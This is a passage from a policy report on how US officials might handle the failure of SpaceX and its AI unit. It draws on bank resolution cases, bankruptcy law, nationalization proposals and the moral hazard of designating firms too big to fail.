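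Suppose a parent has raised $70 billion from shareholders and $70 billion from bondholders. It has put $80 billion into its bank as capital and lent the bank the other $60 billion. The bank then loses $80 billion on bad loans.

| Billions of dollars | Before the loss | After the loss | After resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's assets | 1,000 | 920 | 920 |
| Owed to depositors and other outsiders | 860 | 860 | 860 |
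| Owed to the parent | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The bank's capital | 80 | 0 | 60 |

After the loss, the parent's only valuable asset is its $60 billion loan to the bank. It owes its bondholders $70 billion, so it fails. A new company takes over the bank and cancels the loan, which gives the bank $60 billion of capital again, about 6.5% of its assets. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank opens on Monday. The old shareholders get nothing. The bondholders' debt is turned into shares, which is called a bail-in. They exchange their $70 billion of claims for all the shares in the new company, worth $60 billion, and so recover about 86 cents on the dollar.

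The bank would still need cash if nervous depositors withdrew their money. If an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC run the process and borrow from the Treasury. Two agencies must recommend this, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the president. The failed company's assets repay the loan, and other financial firms cover any shortfall. The FDIC expects the process to take nine months or longer, but nobody has tried it on a bank of this size.

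SpaceX could not use Title II because it is not a financial company. It also has the wrong structure for single point of entry, because Space Exploration Technologies Corp., the company that sold shares to the public, is also the company that contracts with NASA. If that company filed for bankruptcy, the business that flies the astronauts would be in bankruptcy too.

### What officials did in 2023

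California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and put the FDIC in charge of it. The FDIC at first followed its usual rules. Insured depositors would get their money at once, and uninsured depositors would get part of theirs within a week and a certificate for the rest. By Sunday the panic had reached other banks, and officials used an emergency exception to protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Shareholders lost their investments. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) puts the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at about $15.8 billion, which the FDIC had to recover from other banks.

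Silicon Valley Bank had only recently come under the FDIC's planning rules, so officials had little information. The bank also lacked the long-term bonds that a bail-in requires. The FDIC ran it as a temporary "bridge bank" for about two weeks before selling it, and customers kept leaving. Hill calls this the "melting ice cube" problem and prefers to sell a failed bank over a weekend. An AI developer could lose value just as fast, because its engineers and many of its customers can go elsewhere.

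Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, which HSBC bought for £1, was a separate legal company, but it relied on its American parent for technology and could not survive alone.

Credit Suisse was much better prepared. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had worked on a single-point-of-entry resolution with American and British officials for months. On Sunday, March 19, FINMA was ready to wipe out the shareholders and convert more than CHF 50 billion of debt into new shares. The bank would have reopened with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, almost four times what JPMorgan Chase must hold.

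The Swiss government instead arranged for UBS, a larger rival, to buy Credit Suisse. It suspended the shareholders' right to vote on the merger and supported the deal with up to CHF 200 billion of central bank loans. It also promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses after UBS had absorbed the first CHF 5 billion. Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares, while holders of about CHF 16 billion of its riskiest bonds got nothing. In a resolution, the shareholders would have lost everything before the bondholders took any losses. BIS's *Post-turmoil bank failure management* describes the rescue as a series of "ad hoc measures".

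Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want her country to be the first to close a global bank, according to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Swiss officials also feared that large losses for bondholders would spread the panic. Many of the bonds belonged to Americans, and staff at the US securities regulator saw legal problems with exchanging those bonds for shares over a weekend.

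Taxpayers did not lose money, because Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans and UBS gave up the guarantee that August. The legal disputes have lasted longer. A Swiss court cancelled the bond write-down in 2025, as reported in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025). The case was still pending in October 2026, according to *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (Bilanz, 2026). Switzerland's highest court has upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, according to *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026).

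The Financial Stability Board concluded that the planning system was sound because officials could have carried out the plan. That seems generous, since a plan is of limited use if officials avoid it in a crisis. But the preparation gave the Swiss a real alternative in case the talks with UBS failed. The US government would have fewer options with SpaceX. It could not count on a healthy competitor to take over the rockets and satellites in one weekend, and antitrust officials would object if Amazon or Alphabet made an offer for Starlink.

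### Filing for Chapter 11 and the stay on creditors

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while a court oversees a settlement with its creditors. Many airlines have kept flying during Chapter 11, but no developer of a frontier model has gone through it. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, found few AI bankruptcies of any kind. Its main example is Builder.ai, a startup whose supposed AI may have consisted largely of human programmers.

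Suppose that SpaceX's largest computing customers leave in 2028 and lenders refuse to renew its loans. The board decides when to file for bankruptcy, and the holders of Musk's class of shares elect most of the board. Those shares would probably become worthless in bankruptcy, so Musk would have good reason to wait for a last-minute investor. Banks adopted triggers to prevent such delays. After a company files, its existing managers normally stay in charge unless the court finds fraud or gross mismanagement.

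An automatic stay then stops most creditors from collecting debts or seizing property, so a lender could not remove its chips from the Colossus data centers. Because AI chips lose value quickly, the lender can ask the court to lift the stay or to make SpaceX pay for the decline. If an outside company owns the chips and leases them to SpaceX, SpaceX must generally start paying rent again after 60 days.

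In theory the stay applies worldwide, but a creditor with no business in the United States might ignore it and ask a local court to seize a Starlink ground station. Foreign governments could also withdraw Starlink's licenses. Regulators' power to enforce safety rules is largely exempt from the stay, which would help if a model turned out to be dangerous.

### Paying for compute and keeping engineers

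A bankrupt company usually needs a new loan to keep operating. The court can encourage lenders to provide one by letting them be repaid before existing lenders. Six months of computing at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX would cost $7.5 billion, before salaries and other expenses. Private lenders provided about $8 billion for the chemical company LyondellBasell in 2009, one of the largest bankruptcy loans ever. General Motors needed $33.3 billion that year, and only the US and Canadian governments would provide it.

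Chafetz and colleagues warn that when a company builds on someone else's model, lenders may refuse to accept its AI assets as security if it is unclear who owns them. SpaceX owns Grok and its data centers, but lenders may already have claims on the chips, so its best remaining security would be Starlink's income. A bankruptcy court could therefore approve a loan that kept the AI unit running but put Starlink at risk, because the court's main concern would be what creditors recovered from the company as a whole.

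The AI unit could save money if it stopped training new models, which serves no current customer, and kept only the chips it uses to answer users' requests. That would suit hospitals that rely on the existing model, but it would also give the best researchers a reason to look for other jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within three days to leave for Microsoft.

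Bankruptcy makes it harder to keep essential staff. Their shares lose most of their value, and the law severely restricts retention bonuses for executives. Courts can approve bonuses for ordinary engineers, but creditors may object. The staff who protect the model's weights are especially important to keep, since a thief needs only one copy and the company might never notice the theft.

### Contracts, licenses and government work

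A company in Chapter 11 can keep its good contracts and reject its bad ones. A customer whose contract is rejected can claim damages but may recover only a fraction of them. In bankruptcy, SpaceX could reject a computing contract that lost money, leaving another developer to find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere.

Bankruptcy does not give a company rights it never had. If SpaceX licensed news articles to train Grok, the license might forbid a transfer to a buyer. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep such a license itself, as Chafetz and colleagues explain. Federal courts in California and other western states forbid this if the law would block a transfer to someone else, while those in New England are more lenient. Courts also have not settled whether a developer may keep using a trained model after losing the license to its training data, according to *The New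 Distressed Asset*, an article by the law firm Spencer Fane.

Transferring government contracts would require separate permission. NASA would have to consent before a buyer could take over SpaceX's astronaut flights, and the Federal Communications Commission would have to approve the transfer of Starlink's US radio licenses. Buyers of Starshield would need security clearances. These requirements protect the public, but they would make a quick sale difficult unless officials had already decided which buyers they would accept.

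### Selling or reorganizing the company

SpaceX could leave bankruptcy by selling its businesses or by agreeing on a reorganization. In a reorganization, creditors vote on a plan and often become the owners, which would probably end Musk's control. Negotiating the plan can take a year or more, while sales are faster. General Motors moved its best businesses into a new company in 40 days, although its buyer was a government.

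The think tank New Consensus worries that a Chinese company could buy a failed developer's weights cheaply. The US government can already block foreign purchases that threaten national security, including in bankruptcy. In 2013 it allowed the Chinese car parts company Wanxiang to buy most of A123, a bankrupt American battery maker, but A123's military business went to an American buyer. New Consensus would make the national security review automatic. That would be useful, but it would not stop an engineer from leaving with a copy of the weights. SpaceX could also let bidders test Grok without giving them access to its weights, then hand the weights only to the winner.

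Personal data are another obstacle to a sale. The company holds X users' private messages, people's conversations with Grok, and the locations of Starlink customers. If a sale conflicts with the company's privacy policy, the court may appoint a privacy ombudsman, who can advise but not veto. Spencer Fane points out that a court-approved sale might not override European or Californian privacy law. Other AI developers might also want the company's internal chats and emails as training data, although these could contain legal advice or customers' trade secrets.

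A buyer can often avoid taking on a failed company's debts, but if Grok's training infringed copyright, a buyer who kept using the model could still be liable for that use.

No buyer would take on some of the company's duties, but someone would still have to investigate misuse of older models, answer reports of dangerous behavior, and guard retired weights. In *Midlantic*, a 1986 case about contaminated oil, the Supreme Court held that a bankrupt company could not abandon property in violation of laws protecting public health and safety. An AI regulator could make the same argument, but only if a law clearly required the company to secure its models.

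Satellites raise a similar problem. Iridium, a satellite phone company, went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion to build its network. It cut off its commercial customers in March 2000 and prepared to steer its 66 satellites into the atmosphere. Late that year, investors bought the network for $25 million, helped by a $72 million Pentagon contract. The satellites survived because a government needed them, but most customers had already been without service for months.

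### Rules that put the service first

Ordinary bankruptcy law mainly serves creditors, but when a railroad goes bankrupt in the United States, the court must also consider the public interest. It always appoints an independent trustee, and stopping service on a line requires special approval. So that creditors do not wait forever, the court must order the railroad to stop operating and sell its property if it has not approved a reorganization after five years.

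A similar rule would help Starlink and the rockets. An independent trustee could refuse to risk Starlink's income to keep the AI unit open, and Musk would not control the company during the bankruptcy case. But the railroad rules do not provide funding, so a service that loses cash every month would still need a lender.

Britain's special administration regime for energy suppliers also covers funding. A court-appointed administrator must keep energy flowing at the lowest reasonable cost until someone rescues the company or takes over its customers. The government can lend whatever this requires and recover any loss from the industry, and so from households through their energy bills.

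The main case is the energy supplier Bulb, which had about 1.6 million customers when it failed in November 2021. The regulator had moved the customers of smaller failed suppliers to competitors, but Bulb was too big for that. Its customers kept their heat and light during the 13 months before Octopus Energy took them over. Official forecasters at one point expected the rescue to cost £6.5 billion, because wholesale energy prices had soared and the government had chosen not to buy Bulb's energy in advance. Prices then fell, and the support came to roughly £3 billion, which Octopus had repaid by late 2024.

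Bulb's case shows that special administration can protect customers, but the government may not know the cost until afterward. SpaceX would be harder to run than Bulb, which mostly bought energy and sent out bills, because an administrator would have to operate rockets safely and prevent satellites from colliding. The continuity reserve that large AI companies might have to hold could pay for the first few months, and a limit on public loans would force an early decision about which services to close.

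### Turning failed AI companies into public bodies

New Consensus wants the government to keep the technology companies it rescues. A new agency would take over any failing company on its list, remove the managers, wipe out the shareholders' stakes and convert the company into a public body. An AI developer would become a research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A cloud company would become a public utility that gave researchers and startups cheap computing. The agency could also override orders to delete models or data.

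A fixed rule would set the price:

Price = tangible assets at today's liquidation value + proven intellectual property − liabilities

Software and patents are "proven" only if they have already earned money, and hopes of future earnings are not counted. Suppose a developer's chips and buildings would now sell for $20 billion, its proven software is worth $5 billion, and it owes $40 billion. It owes $15 billion more than its assets are worth, so shareholders get nothing.

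The rule does less to prevent a rescue of lenders. New Consensus would have the government take on the company's senior debt. If $30 billion of the $40 billion in debt were senior, the government would owe $30 billion for assets worth $25 billion. The senior lenders would be at least $5 billion better off than in a liquidation, unless the agency first negotiated the debt down.

Insurance premiums from the listed companies and a tax on advanced chips and large training runs would fund the program. New Consensus suggests a rate for its similar charge on banks but not for the chip tax. The sums would have to be large. CERN's annual budget is roughly $1.5 billion, and SpaceX's AI unit spends that much on capital projects in little more than a week. A public institute could keep an existing model running for far less, but it would soon fall behind if it stopped training new ones.

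In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a similar proposal for OpenAI and Anthropic. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the two developers may be useful to the public without ever earning enough for shareholders, because models lose value within months and competitors give similar ones away. Under the proposal, if the companies failed, national laboratories would develop the models and regulated utilities would run the data centers. Anthropic has since gone public, so the market has not rejected it so far.

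The essay on Schneier's site proposes bringing pay into line with the civil service. That is fair to taxpayers, but private competitors could then hire most of the researchers, leaving the government with an aging model and few people to work on it. Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed to the federal deficit and said that private buyers would buy the conglomerate's parts. Another feared that the current administration would use the laboratories for political control.

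The most serious objection is the fear of political control. New Consensus would give scientists, employees and civil society groups seats on the boards, which might help. But a government that owned Grok and X would control a leading source of answers and the network where people discussed them. Temporary control can also last a long time. New Consensus's model for running a failed company is the government's 2008 takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both were still under federal control more than 15 years later.

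New Consensus is right that selling a failed developer to Google or Microsoft would concentrate the industry further. Its comparison of public conversion with an immediate shutdown is less convincing, because a large company would normally enter Chapter 11 and keep operating if someone financed it. Public ownership makes most sense as a last resort for a service that many people need and no acceptable buyer wants. Neither proposal covers rockets or satellites, the parts of SpaceX most likely to fit that description.

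### A workable plan for SpaceX

A plan for SpaceX should treat its businesses differently, because they do not all need to survive.

| Business | Aim if the group fails | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets and crew capsules | Keep flying astronauts and national security missions | A separate company with its own staff and contracts; buyers NASA and the military would accept |
| Starlink and Starshield | Keep the networks running and replace old satellites | Licenses, ground stations and software that work without the AI unit |
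| Data centers | Serve outside developers until they can move | Prepaid electricity, key technicians and notice periods longer than 90 days |
| Grok | Sell it to an approved buyer, or close it with notice | A record of every copy of the weights; guaranteed pay for the security team |
| X | Sell it, or close it after users have saved their data | User data kept apart from the other businesses |

SpaceX would first have to change its structure. A new parent company could own the rocket and satellite company and a separate AI company, and owe as much of the group's debt as lenders would allow. If the AI business collapsed, the parent could fail as in the bank example. The parent's bondholders would take over the shares of the rocket and satellite company, which would stay out of bankruptcy.

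The plan also needs a trigger. At early 2026 rates, the rocket business loses about $0.7 billion a quarter and spends another $1.1 billion on capital projects, for a total of $7.2 billion a year. If Starlink lost half its revenue, it would need about $1 billion more. SpaceX should therefore prepare to file for bankruptcy while it still has at least $8 billion that lenders cannot take, plus the cost of safely closing or selling the AI businesses. The group spent $8 billion on capital projects in less than six weeks in the third quarter of 2026, so the board would have to stop ordering chips well before cash fell to the trigger level. Independent directors should have the power to act on the trigger, because Musk could otherwise delay the board's decision.

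Officials should test the plan every year. They could ask SpaceX to run Starlink for a day without the AI unit's staff or data centers, and to name within 24 hours the engineers it could not do without. Only officials with clearances could review the section on Starshield.

Finally, the plan should set aside money to bring the satellites down safely if no buyer appears. Someone would have to keep steering them until the last one had burned up.

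## Whether designation would encourage bailouts

Critics argue that designation creates moral hazard because lenders may read it as a promise of rescue. A plan for handling a company's failure saves taxpayers money only if the government follows it. Switzerland had a finished plan for Credit Suisse in 2023 but arranged a rescue anyway.

### How an expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper

A company that might fail has to pay its lenders extra interest to cover their expected losses:

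Extra interest = yearly chance of failure × chance of no rescue × share of the loan lost

Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money without a rescue. Lenders who expect no help need an extra 1.2 percentage points of interest to cover that risk. If they think there is a 50% chance the government would repay them, they need only 0.6 points. On $40 billion of debt, the difference saves the company $240 million a year, while taxpayers take on the risk without being paid for it.

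Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to ask how a company will spend their money, and managers may take bigger risks. Johnson (2025), an economist at MIT, told Congress that bank executives collect large bonuses in good times, while in bad times the authorities feel pressure to step in. Musk's incentives are partly similar. He might prefer a gamble that could meet the conditions on his restricted shares to a safe plan that would not. But he also has a fortune in ordinary SpaceX shares to lose.

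An expected rescue may also reward growth. The economists Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in eight deals that took the merged bank past $100 billion of assets, a size at which many investors expected government help. AI companies could similarly try to reach the threshold for designation if lenders treated designation as a guarantee.

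### The reply

Defenders of designation answer that lenders can work out which companies a government needs. The US government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971, AIG in 2008 and General Motors in 2009, though none of them had been designated as systemically important. Johnson recalls that Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive wrote to a Senate committee in 2015 that the bank "does not present systemic risks". In 2023, officials protected all its deposits.

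On this view, an indispensable company can borrow cheaply whether or not officials designate it. Designation at least requires the company to hold reserves and plan for failure in return, and it gives the government an alternative to a rescue. MetLife sued to escape designation, which would make little sense if the status were mainly a subsidy.

The reply is less convincing for mid-sized companies. Lenders already know that NASA needs SpaceX, but they may be unsure whether the government needs a mid-sized cloud company, and designating the company could convince them that it does.

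### What happened to large banks after 2008

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimated how likely investors thought a bank rescue was. They modelled six large American banks using the banks' accounts and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Share and option prices help show how close investors thought a bank was to insolvency. If a bank seemed close to insolvency but could still borrow cheaply, lenders presumably expected a rescue.

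Before the crisis, investors saw only about a 5% chance that the government would let one of these banks fail without a rescue, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). That rose to about 10% after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20%. After controlling for insolvency risk, Berndt and colleagues found that wholesale debt, which banks borrow from professional investors, cost these banks about 170% more than before. The formula above gives a similar increase of 160% in the extra interest if the chance of no rescue rises from 5% to an average of 13%.

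So lenders became less confident of a rescue even though regulators had put these banks on a public list. But most of the guarantee remained, since the model still implies a rescue chance of about 87%. That estimate depends on how well the model measures insolvency risk, which nobody can observe directly.

The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) covers more countries and is less encouraging. Systemically important banks could still borrow more cheaply than other banks. This advantage had shrunk since 2012 but remained at least as large as before the crisis.

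The two findings can both be true, because a guarantee is worth little when lenders think failure is very unlikely. Suppose lenders in 2006 saw a 0.1% yearly chance that a bank would fail, were 95% sure it would be rescued if it did, and expected to lose 60% of their money without a rescue. The guarantee would lower the bank's interest rate by about 0.06 percentage points. If they later saw a 0.5% chance of failure and were 87% sure of a rescue, it would lower the rate by 0.26 points, even though lenders had become less sure that a failing bank would be rescued.

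Low interest rates and other new rules may also have affected borrowing costs, so the Financial Stability Board did not claim that the reforms had caused the decline since 2012. But the advantage tended to be smaller in countries that had done more to prepare for bank failures. Investors also treated the debt of parent companies, which would bear the losses in a planned resolution, as riskier than the debt of the operating banks below them. The systemically important banks lost domestic market share, which is evidence against the idea that designation rewards growth.

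*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found that the too-big-to-fail subsidy had fallen in the United States and Europe but not in Asia. Large Asian banks were on the same international list of systemically important banks, so the list alone cannot explain the difference. Rating agencies considered American and European plans for handling failed banks more credible, which suggests that lenders respond more to these plans than to designation.

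These international studies predate the rescues of 2023. The economist Martin Hellwig had already warned, in *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, of gaps in the funding and politics of bank resolution, and the rescue of Credit Suisse confirmed his warning about the politics.

### How share prices reacted

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has designated only four companies outside banking, too few for a statistical test. An episode from 1984 comes closer to testing the objection in isolation. After the rescue of the bank Continental Illinois, a federal bank regulator told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that when the news came out, shares in the eleven banks gained about 1.3% on average relative to the market, while shares in other banks lost value.

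Those banks got an implied guarantee without new duties. After 2008, regulators combined the label with stricter rules. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt found in 2015 that the new international rules reduced the value of the banks they covered, but that officially naming those banks offset part of the loss. Investors evidently saw some benefit in the label, as the objection predicts, but expected the duties to cost the banks more than the label was worth.

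MetLife's shares rose about 5% on the day it won its case in March 2016. General Electric's rose almost 11% when it announced the sale of most of GE Capital, but it also announced a share buyback of up to $50 billion that day, so the gain is weak evidence about designation. Share prices also reflect both the cost of new duties and any saving on debt, so neither rise shows whether lenders expected a rescue.

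### Companies funded mostly by shareholders

A guarantee on debt matters less to a company with little debt relative to its profit. Suppose a bank earns $10 billion a year and has $300 billion of uninsured borrowing. If an expected rescue cuts its interest rate by half a percentage point, it saves $1.5 billion a year, or 15% of its profit. SpaceX would owe about $79 billion if it drew all of October's $40 billion chip financing on top of its mid-2026 debt. The same rate cut would save it about $400 million a year, or 3.5% of its annualized third-quarter operating profit.

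The saving would grow with the debt. If SpaceX owed $175 billion in 2029, half of what some analysts forecast, an interest rate half a percentage point lower would save it $875 million a year.

Shareholders might benefit too. Liberty Street Economics notes that banks likely to get a bailout can raise both debt and equity more cheaply. But shareholders can't count on generous terms. AIG's shareholders gave up nearly 80% of the company, and General Motors' old ones lost everything.

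The regional estimates also compare banks with large companies outside finance, which assumes that those companies have no government guarantee. If investors already expect the government to rescue SpaceX or Microsoft, this method would miss the subsidy those companies receive. The bank studies are therefore better evidence of how lenders respond to credible failure plans than of the size of an AI company's subsidy.

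### OpenAI and the "backstop"

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark after a public outcry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Quartz observed that the White House and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, both opposed a bailout.

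Later that month Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats this remark as an early hint of a bailout. It is weak evidence of one, because a government can refuse to save one developer and still favor policies that help the whole industry grow. But lenders might reasonably doubt that the government would withhold help if several developers failed at once.

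Sacks's point about competitors is also much stronger for OpenAI than for SpaceX, since no other American company could quickly take over regular crew flights to the space station.

### Leicht, the Open Markets Institute and Schiff

Anton Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from seeming indispensable than it would from a bailout. Politicians who fear a stock market crash are more likely to keep supporting AI, and investors who expect government help are more willing to sign large deals. The impression works best while it stays vague, since the White House had to deny a backstop once Friar had mentioned one openly.

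If Leicht is right, designation could reduce moral hazard by forcing officials to say in advance what they would and would not save, but a list of designated companies that left this open would increase moral hazard.

Leicht doubts that a bailout would come. Governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, and OpenAI employs relatively few people. Others could use its data centers and hire its staff, and a crash would cast doubt on the claim that AI was strategically vital. A bailout would also be very unpopular. Except for unpopularity, these reasons are weaker for SpaceX, because a collapse in AI revenue would not make NASA or the military less dependent on its rockets.

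Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets Institute's 2026 report, wants failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy. These companies do not hold the money that households use to pay bills, so a court can freeze their debts without starting a bank panic. Saving jobs is also a weaker reason to rescue them than it was for carmakers. Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors did in 2008. Scherer adds that each bailout encourages companies to take excessive risks.

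His case for bankruptcy is persuasive for a chatbot developer, but some of his supporting claims now look weak. He called AI "a money incinerator" a few months before SpaceX's AI unit took in $7.56 billion in one quarter. He also argues that generative AI is too unreliable for military use, but reports that US forces used a system built on Claude to rank targets in the Iran war. A government is more likely to rescue a supplier that its military uses, whether or not that use was wise.

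Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, summarized his November article in the *Wall Street Journal* with the line "No AI company is too big to fail". Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that he planned to introduce a Senate resolution against bailouts. Two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, had unveiled a similar one in October. Luckey (2026) explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that the House resolution would oppose rescues of AI companies and of financial firms that become insolvent because they invested in AI. The resolution also calls for more disclosure of AI debt and help for affected households.

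The House resolution is nonbinding and would not change existing laws on federal assistance. Lenders may still take it as a sign that a rescue would be politically damaging. But it would not give officials a way to keep essential services running while lenders took losses.

### Why the promise is hard to keep

Scherer, in *The AI bubble could burst*, a later article, urges regulators to commit to no AI bailouts. The difficulty is that a government makes such a promise in a calm year and has to keep it in a crisis. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Once a company is failing, the government will keep its word only if:

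Harm from letting the company fail < cost of the rescue + harm from encouraging future risks

Suppose SpaceX's failure would ground its rockets and do $20 billion of harm to civil and military space programs. A rescue would cost $8 billion, and officials value the harm from encouraging future risks at $5 billion. Officials who had promised not to rescue the company would break that promise, because the harm from failure would exceed the $13 billion total for a rescue. If preparation reduced the harm from failure to $6 billion, they would keep it. Lenders can make the same calculation beforehand, so they would believe the promise only in the second case.

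The 1971 bailout of Lockheed is a close precedent. Lockheed was the largest American defense contractor, but much of its trouble came from a civilian airliner whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt. Congress agreed to guarantee $250 million of loans, with the Senate approving the measure by one vote. A commercial gamble had endangered a company that the military needed, and AI spending might do the same to SpaceX.

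Reliance on a company can also look greater than it is. In 2020 Congress set aside $17 billion for businesses critical to national security. The Treasury lent $700 million of this to YRC, a struggling trucking company that carried military freight. YRC, by then renamed Yellow, closed in 2023, and other carriers took over its customers. Yellow repaid the loan, but the country could evidently manage without the company.

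When President Trump and Musk quarreled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them without harming the Defense Department or NASA, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Any lender that read the report would have had good reason to doubt a government promise not to bail out the company.

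The government could also rescue a company through purchases that don't look like a bailout. NASA could pay years in advance for flights, or the Pentagon could buy more satellite service than it needed. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout is already under way in the form of existing federal investments, tax credits and a $1 billion loan for a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft was not failing, so this stretches the meaning of "bailout", but the examples show how much support a government can give without calling it a rescue.

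### What would make the promise credible

The government's best protection against having to bail out SpaceX is a second supplier. In April 2025 the US Space Force divided 54 future launches among SpaceX (28), United Launch Alliance (19) and Blue Origin (7). Contracts alone are not enough, since SpaceX still flew nearly all of that year's medium and heavy national security missions. The government may have to pay more per launch to keep a competitor flying regularly, so that it can let SpaceX's investors lose money.

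Ring-fencing the rockets and Starlink would also help, because lenders to the AI business would know that officials could let that business fail without stopping launches.

The law should also distinguish between saving a service and saving its investors. It could allow emergency loans only to keep named critical functions running, require those loans to be repaid before older debts, and forbid any guarantee of existing debt. Shareholders would lose their stakes before taxpayers took any loss. Officials would then have a legal way to keep astronaut flights running, and less excuse to protect the lenders that financed AI chips.

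Legal limits can slow a rescue but not rule it out. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has not been allowed to lend to a single failing company as it did to AIG, but Congress can still authorize a new rescue, as it did for companies hurt by the pandemic. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali says lawmakers should prepare their response before a crash. Congress would find a bailout much harder to refuse if it had no other option ready.

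If lenders still expected a rescue after all this, a fee could take back the subsidy. The right rate would be hard to estimate, and paying a fee might make the company and its lenders feel entitled to help. Putting the money into the company's own continuity reserve would partly avoid that problem, because the reserve would pay to keep services running instead of repaying lenders.

Lenders will probably learn most from what the government does when an AI company fails. If a neocloud such as CoreWeave went bankrupt and officials let its bondholders take their losses, other lenders would have reason to believe a promise not to bail out AI companies. That outcome would be weaker evidence about SpaceX, because the government needs Falcon rockets far more than it needs CoreWeave.

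## Who would designate, and under what law

No American official can currently designate SpaceX and attach duties that cover the whole group. Congress would have to create that power and decide who should hold it. It could widen the mandate of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, choose the cybersecurity agency CISA, or set up a new federal agency. It could also give the power to an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

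### The possible decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Authority now | What Congress would have to add | Expertise | Main political weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Council | Designates financial companies and payment utilities | A test that covers nonfinancial companies and harm outside finance | Debt and financial contagion | The Treasury Secretary's veto |
| CISA with sector regulators | Keeps a secret list that carries no duties | Binding duties, penalties and access to a group's finances | Outages and cyberattacks | A director the president can dismiss |
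| New agency | None | A full statute, budget and staff | Whatever it could hire | Leaders the president can dismiss |
| FINRA-style body | None | Compulsory membership and a supervising agency | Testing AI models | Funding and board members from industry |

The Council has the most experience of designation, and Congress could drop the 85% test with a short amendment. Supervision would be harder to arrange, because the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that the Council designates and has little expertise in rockets. Congress could instead let each business keep its existing regulator, as clearing houses do. For SpaceX, that would mean the Federal Aviation Administration for launches and the Federal Communications Commission for Starlink, but Grok and the data centers have no obvious regulator. Thomas (2026) calls committees of several agencies cumbersome in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier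 AI*, and the Council's four designations in 16 years support that view.

CISA knows more about how a failed service affects its customers, but it has no reason to study a company's debts. Its role in AI policy is still mostly advisory. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) tells developers and infrastructure companies to watch for CISA guidance under a June 2026 order. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That April, President Trump ordered an investigation of its first director, Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the 2020 election, and suspended security clearances at the company where Krebs worked. A later director might hesitate to designate a company whose owner was close to the president.

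A new agency could examine a whole conglomerate from the start. Thomas considers this the cleanest option but the hardest to get through Congress, and expects it could take years to set up. *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI* (Tyson, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would pause AI research until a federal department existed to regulate it. The pause makes the bill very unlikely to pass. New agencies are also vulnerable. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

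Congress used to protect regulators from such pressure by giving commissioners fixed terms. Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The Federal Reserve may be an exception, because the Court has described it as unique. Most of the Council's other voting members now keep their jobs only as long as the president wants them to.

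### The FINRA-style proposal

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, the plan would let Wall Street and the AI companies set safety standards jointly, and Musk and others praised Hassabis's recommendations. The White House was reviewing the plan in July, but no such body seems to exist yet.

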